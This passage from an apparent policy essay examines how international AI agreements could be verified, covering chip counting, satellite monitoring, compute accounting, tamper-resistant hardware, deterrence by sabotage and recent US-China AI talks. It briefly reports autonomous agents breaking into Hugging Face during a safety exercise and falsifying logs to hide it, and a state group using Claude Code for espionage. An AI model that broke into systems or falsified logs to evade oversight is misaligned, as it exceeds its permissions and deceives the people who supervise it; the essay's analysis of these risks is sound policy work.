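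| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Inspectors who checked a cluster of 10,000 H100s every three months would have time to notice a violation of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit, but they would need to watch the cluster continuously if the limit were 10²⁴. The comparison with plutonium is also flawed because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about half every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this way.

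### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that declared chips are not used for anything forbidden. Most of the proposals cover the third task in more detail than the other two.

A chip inventory could support the claim that a country has a certain number of chips at certain sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start the inventory immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. New chips are fairly easy to follow because the supply chain depends on a few companies. These include TSMC, the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the most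 advanced machines for printing circuits.

Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had placed only 15 percent in particular data centers. Epoch AI was using public sources and looking only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and spies could do better. But a treaty would start with a large stock of existing chips and would depend on each country's declarations to locate them.

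A full inventory of chips would show a rival how much computing power a country could mobilize and which buildings to bomb in a war. Chips could instead exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would reveal only each chip's general location. Each chip would need a secret digital key inside it that even a government holding the chip could not extract, and Scher and Thiergart think chip security probably has to improve first.

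### Finding data centers

Satellites can support a different claim, that a country has no large undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people, and leave fewer permits and sales records. There are also many more buildings of that size to check.

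Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the limit. By the table above, a cluster that size would take ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A cluster of 16 H100s, the treaty's monitoring threshold, is also hundreds of times too small for satellites to detect, so the treaty relies heavily on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, searching for hidden sites will become impractical before the other two tasks do.

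Satellite monitoring is available now, and because it requires no access, it reveals little that a rival with satellites did not already know. However, it shows little about what a data center is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and found no published estimate of how often relying on it would raise false alarms.

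People may notice violations that satellites miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. All three have long precedents and could begin with little preparation. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

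### Records of what the chips did

To verify a limit on training, inspectors also need to know how a country is using its declared chips. One method is compute accounting, in which a data center records its work and inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can. The chip-hours they cannot confirm must be too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose Southland has 100,000 H100s and inspectors review 90 days of their use, or 216 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. To rule out a run that large, inspectors have to account for at least 147 million chip-hours, or 68 percent of the total. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, they have to account for 97 percent, and if it is 10²⁴, 99.7 percent. A strict limit therefore leaves both sides hardly any room for confidential work.

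Some of the technology for verifying limits on AI already exists. To bill their customers, cloud companies record which chips each one uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a government trying to disguise its activity. Errors would be a problem even without deception. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden and the software misjudges 5 percent of jobs of either kind, it will flag about 10 forbidden jobs and 50 permitted ones. Inspectors would then want to examine the permitted jobs too, though some might be secret.

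A stronger check is to rerun part of the declared work and see whether the results match. Inspectors would need a data center that both countries trusted with the code and data, and none exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could compare the record with the declared work, but it could not reveal a cluster they did not know about.

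Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Those records described weapons the treaty covered, but a complete record of an AI cluster could also show how a company trains its models, which products it is preparing and how much of its work is for the military.

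Scher and Thiergart like a cruder method that requires no access to code. Inspectors would put chips in small groups, for example of 128, and limit how much data could pass into or out of each group. Because answering users' questions requires little of this data transfer, while training a large model across many groups requires a great deal, the limit would support the claim that the chips are not taking part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably apply it with small changes to existing equipment.

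If no method gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This reveals almost nothing about past work and is easy to check, but the owner can't earn money from the chips or use them for research while they are off.

### Chips that prove what they computed

The most ambitious proposals would build verification into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a small second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It monitors the chip's work and issues a signed statement about it, such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train". In principle, the rival could check the statement without seeing the model, the data or the code. A flexHEG could also enforce a limit by blocking work that breaks it.

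Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take random samples from the production line. If they examine one device in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 faulty devices is

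1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

If 100 devices are faulty, the chance that sampling detects any of them is only about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore better at catching tampering on the scale needed for a large training run than at catching a few bad devices.

Ansari found no working prototype of this kind of metering and rates it as still needing research. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and did not make them secure. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the devices to spread widely, or about six to eight years in all. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which engineers might design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. The estimates partly concern different devices, but on either one the metering would come too late to help a treaty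 that took effect in 2027.

Ansari also found that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari argues that it may be enough for a device to show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than be impossible to break into.

### Confidence in four kinds of limit

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and three use people. But they warn that the technical methods will probably remain possible to circumvent until research has advanced a good deal. How much confidence is possible today depends on what the agreement limits:

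| Limit | What inspectors could establish with today's methods | Main gap | What checking would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How many chips are at declared sites | Older chips that nobody has located | Size and location of data centers |
| Size of training runs | That certain chips are off, or closely supervised | Secure records that protect secrets | Research methods and plans |
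| Test score | That a particular model got a particular score | Other models, and hidden abilities | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Military use | Some visible actions, usually afterward | What software does inside a command system | War plans and intelligence sources |

Inspectors could verify a chip count with the most confidence, because they can count chips in a building much as CFE inspectors counted tanks. Undeclared chips would still make the total uncertain, but that uncertainty should shrink as old chips wear out, if inspectors track the new ones.

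Verifying a limit on training requires a reliable count of chips and knowledge of what they are doing. If both sides accepted inspectors inside their data centers, today's tools would give reasonable confidence about very large training runs but poor confidence about small ones.

To rely on a test score, inspectors have to know that the model they test is the one its owner uses. Some AI chips have secure areas that can run a test both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

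A ban on a military use is usually the hardest to verify in advance, since checking it could mean examining the systems a country would fight with. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behavior, because others can observe its effects. For example, a country would notice an attack that shut down its power grid, but only after the damage was done, and it might not be able to prove who was responsible or whether AI was involved.

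### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at working out other secrets from the same data. A rival might infer from a series of routine reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centers are. It could also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI.

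Daley expects this to create a loop. Southland fears what Northland could infer, so it provides less data. Northland becomes less certain that Southland is complying. Opponents of the agreement in Northland use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes Southland more fearful. Opponents of the nuclear test ban argued similarly. They pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion and assumed that a rival could easily arrange this, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

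In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access Northland needs and the access Southland can safely give. Suppose Northland needs eight inspections a year and Southland can tolerate ten. New software lets Northland manage with five. If each inspection now reveals so much that Southland will tolerate only three, no deal is possible. If Southland will still tolerate seven, a deal is as easy to reach as before, with fewer inspections. Daley shows that the first outcome is possible but has no evidence that it is more likely than the second. The INF sensor is an example of the second outcome, because it was designed to answer one narrow question.

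Daley's main remedy, "filterability", would apply that idea to AI. Under it, a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six small verification tasks, but not in a system facing a hostile government. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving the data to a neutral third party, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one.

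Daley also proposes that trusted experts test claims that someone could cheat. They would use methods agreed in advance and publish their conclusions with a margin of error but without the details. This would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable violation as likely. Rivals could start testing equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI requires much shorter rounds of testing.

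These remedies assume that both governments want an agreement. Daley has in mind a modest one, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping anything. Even this agreement might not appeal to a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent, since advance warning would mainly help its rival.

The warning also has to arrive before training ends, because the owner can copy a finished model. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so an inspection that took six weeks to arrange would come too late.

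## Which AI agreements need a measured balance, and which do not?

Two rivals can agree on rules for AI without first deciding which of them is ahead, but only if neither needs the agreement to preserve a balance. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two assurances a state might want. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, AI development will not let one state get far ahead of another. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state's AI development will not threaten others' security, even if that state gets ahead.

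A balance-of-power guarantee requires the parties to compare the two sides and keep comparing them as both improve. A sovereignty guarantee requires only that each side stay above a minimum level of capability. Suppose Southland can deter an attack if at least 300 of its nuclear warheads would survive one. Northland could then have far better AI and a much larger economy without breaking the guarantee, as long as nothing it built would leave Southland with fewer than 300 surviving warheads.

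The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses so that each side could still retaliate. Aarne and Petrie think states could restrict such defenses again fairly easily. Unforeseen technologies are a much harder problem, because one of them might let Northland find and destroy Southland's whole arsenal at once. To be sure Northland was not developing one, Southland would have to monitor all of Northland's research.

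A broader sovereignty guarantee would also protect countries without nuclear arms by ruling out powerful new offensive weapons. In one of their most speculative ideas, Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone designed not to take part in offensive missions, with a tamper-resistant chip to prove that the restriction is in place. But an army may bomb a missile base inside enemy territory and call that defense. The drone's owner might also swap the chip for an unrestricted one as soon as a war began.

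### Why waiting weakens the laggard

A leading state would rather give a sovereignty guarantee, because it can keep developing AI and retain most of the benefits. The lagging state has reason to want a balance-of-power guarantee instead, because it may have no way to enforce a promise once its rival is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose Northland and Southland both want a region that yields 10 units of wealth a year for ten years. They are equally strong today, and a war would cost each of them 10 units. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all 100 units, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. Both would do better to split the yield and get 50 each.

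But Northland's AI will give it a 90 percent chance of winning any war that starts after the second year. By then the region has 80 units left to yield. Southland could expect only 8 − 10 = −2 from fighting for them, so it would not fight. Northland could therefore stop sharing and keep all 80.

Southland can foresee this. Even if Northland offers it the region's entire yield for the first two years, Southland gets 20, less than the 40 it can expect from fighting now. Northland's promise to keep sharing would satisfy both sides if Southland could believe it, but Northland will have no reason to honor it. The two states may therefore fight a war that leaves both worse off.

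A balance-of-power guarantee solves the problem by preventing the shift. If the odds of winning a war stay even, each side can expect 30 units from fighting over the last 80 and 40 from continuing to share them, so neither has a reason to break the deal.

Southland's bargaining power also disappears over time. It can demand at least 40 units today but nothing after the second year. Aarne and Petrie expect laggards to see this and push for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have military and economic leverage. A laggard with nuclear weapons could still make demands later, but from a weaker position.

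If both sides had nuclear weapons, each side's losses from a war might be 100 instead of 10. Southland would then expect 50 − 100 = −50 from fighting now and would rather lose the region. A laggard with nuclear weapons is therefore much less likely to start an open war over AI, though it might still try something that risks smaller losses, such as sabotage.

### Seven ways to preserve a balance

Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to provide a balance-of-power guarantee, which states could combine. The last column of the table assumes that Northland is ahead in both models and chips:

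| Option | What the parties must measure | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on model size, training data or training compute | The inputs to each large training run | Southland, though Northland can use its spare chips for other AI work |
| Caps on data-center capacity | Each country's total stock of chips | Southland if the caps are equal, Northland if they freeze existing stocks |
| Caps on test results | The abilities of every advanced model | Southland, which can catch up to the cap |
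| Shared access to leading models | Whether the shared model is really the best one | Southland |
| Mutual veto | Whether an activity is one the veto covers | Southland, which can threaten to stop Northland |
| Joint project | Advanced AI work outside the project | Southland, unless Northland controls the project |
| Limits on military forces | Numbers of drones, missiles and other weapons | Southland, if Northland needs new weapons to exploit its lead |

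Southland gains in almost every row because the guarantee is meant to hold the leader back. Northland gets a rival with less reason to attack or sabotage it, which may or may not be worth what Northland gives up.

Under a cap on training runs, Northland could still pull further ahead by using its spare chips for AI research. A cap on data centers would limit that research. Caps on test results would restrict the models' abilities more directly, but only if a hostile owner could not fool the tests.

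Under shared access, Northland would train the best model and Southland would run it on its own chips. Special hardware would stop Southland from copying the weights or removing the safeguards, and would stop Northland from withdrawing the model or watching what Southland did with it. Northland could charge a market price. Nobody would have to calculate a ratio of capabilities, since both states would use the same model. But if Northland had 5 million chips and Southland had 3 million, Southland could run only three copies for every five of Northland's.

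In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe a discouraging precedent for sharing. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed making nuclear materials and expertise available for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. The hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe is meant to prevent such diversion by letting a state use a model without possessing it, but no such hardware is ready yet.

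A mutual veto would let each side shut down much of the other's AI hardware by refusing to renew a digital license that the chips need. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use it regularly. Southland would threaten to use it to make Northland slow down or share its technology. The two governments would not need an agreed measure of the balance, because each could decide for itself when it had fallen too far behind. But it is hard to imagine either government letting a rival switch off computers that its banks, hospitals and army rely on. A veto over new kinds of training run would be less dangerous, but the parties would have to define "new".

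In a joint project, the rivals would develop the most advanced models together and watch for similar work elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political ask but think it could grow out of sharing or vetoes.

The last option is to count weapons, as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe did, and ignore AI. If Northland has to build millions of drones to turn better AI into a military advantage, a cap on drones would limit that advantage however good its models became. The cap would fail if the advantage came from better hacking, strategy or persuasion, since none of these needs new weapons. Northland could also get around the cap by converting a large fleet of civilian drones to military use.

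### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data center. Knowing this, no state would try. Aarne and Petrie describe their mutual veto as a less explosive version of the same idea.

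MAIM requires no treaty and no shared measure, but each side still has to estimate how close the other is to a decisive lead. Suppose Southland rates the harm from Northland gaining such a lead at 100 and the harm from a war at 400. Sabotage would halve the chance that Northland's project succeeds, but it would also carry a 5 percent risk of war, which is an expected harm of 20. If Southland thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of success, sabotage would reduce the expected harm from a Northland lead by only 15, so Southland holds back. If Southland thinks the chance is 60 percent, the reduction is 30, so it sabotages the project.

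In this example, Southland attacks once its estimate passes 40 percent. Northland knows neither the estimate nor the threshold, so it could provoke an attack by accident or ignore a serious threat. An exaggerated report about a new model could trigger an attack just as the model itself could.

Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes ways a state might protect its AI projects from attack, some of which would undermine MAIM. The state could harden its data centers, hide them or spread the work over several sites. It could threaten to retaliate, but that threat is less credible against covert sabotage, because the state may not be able to prove who was responsible. Or it could offer its rivals information or technology to give them less reason to attack, which would bring the two sides back to negotiating.

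### Warnings, promises and hotlines

Some agreements try to prevent surprises without changing the balance. An agreement to give advance warning of large training runs would work like the 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The parties would have to agree on what size of run counts as large, but not on a ratio between their capabilities. They would also have to revise that threshold as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. The laggard would probably learn more from the warnings than the leader would.

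A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons needs even less measurement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country could easily check whether the other keeps this promise, but neither has much reason to let software start a nuclear war. The promise doesn't cover AI that warns of an attack or suggests how to respond, and such a system could mislead a president who still made the final decision.

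Incident channels let governments explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government of an attack.

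Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Either government could lie about an incident, so the staff on each side would also need some evidence to support their explanations.

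Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggest a more ambitious arrangement that also avoids measuring the balance. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of large markets. If the standards worked, states could later negotiate limits on military AI without having to inspect civilian AI too. But a military that benefits from hiding its AI among civilian systems would have little reason to mark it.

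### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in 2024, after a summit in San Francisco. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American controls on chips. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America, not from the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions.

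In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls this a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

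Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks that the September arrangements are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and improve communication, rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

Such measures have a mixed record but have been useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a related system to cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about election interference. But states can easily abandon these measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. Lonergan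 sees some value even in that, because a country that departs from an established practice gives its rivals an early warning.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due by November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The main result he announced afterward was an understanding about military AI, but according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it.

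Bessent described this understanding in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These differ greatly in a campaign like the one against Iran, where software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. The first version would require a person to take part in the decision on each target, while the second would require only that a person order the campaign.

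Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even the stricter version could have little effect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

### The case for keeping the lead

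Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether, for two main reasons. First, they expect China to cheat, because the Communist Party could exempt Chinese companies from a treaty, while courts would make American companies obey it. Second, they think a slowdown would help China even if the rules looked equal, because China is behind in models and chips. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, software and expertise.

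Dodge and Hochberg give reasons for distrust. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and had broken into roughly four of them. Dodge and Hochberg point out that China had proposed a world organization for AI cooperation only months before. They also cite Germany's violations of the 1919 peace treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish.

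The effect of cheating depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose Northland is seven months ahead when both sides agree to stop for a year. If both comply, Northland is still seven months ahead when they resume. If Southland secretly continues at its old pace, it catches up after seven months and ends the year five months ahead. If Northland discovers the cheating after two months and restarts, it keeps a five-month lead. China's pace might fall during a pause, because its developers now learn a great deal from American models.

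A short pause on very large training runs is therefore less risky than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because inspectors and satellites have a good chance of finding the data centers involved. Their objection is stronger against a long pause, since better algorithms would let a cheater use smaller sites. The German example also shows that detecting a violation achieves nothing if the other side is unwilling to respond.

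Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is harder to reconcile with their own policy of export controls. They hold that computing power, model weights, talent and electricity cannot be subject to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument.) But export controls on chips also require a government to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that smugglers and cloud services have got around the existing controls. Export controls do have one advantage over a treaty, because the United States can impose them without China's consent or Chinese inspectors.

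The policy also does nothing about the commitment problem. If China expected to fall permanently behind, it would have more reason to steal models or sabotage American projects. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. He also argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, which could cause a disaster no matter which side was ahead. In the same volume, Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other can do.

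Some American politicians want limits for reasons largely unrelated to the military balance. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. A pause doesn't require countries to agree on a ratio of capabilities, although it would keep the leading country ahead for as long as it lasted. But Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI.

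Chinese leaders speak more warmly of cooperation. The Communist Party's newspaper called AI a "new frontier" for working with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). China's ministries had just objected to new American limits on renting advanced chips. These positions are more consistent with wanting to catch up than with wanting a treaty that freezes the current balance.

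Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, thinks Washington wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent similarly insisted in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead and that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September arrangements may be close to the most that relations allow. He told a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
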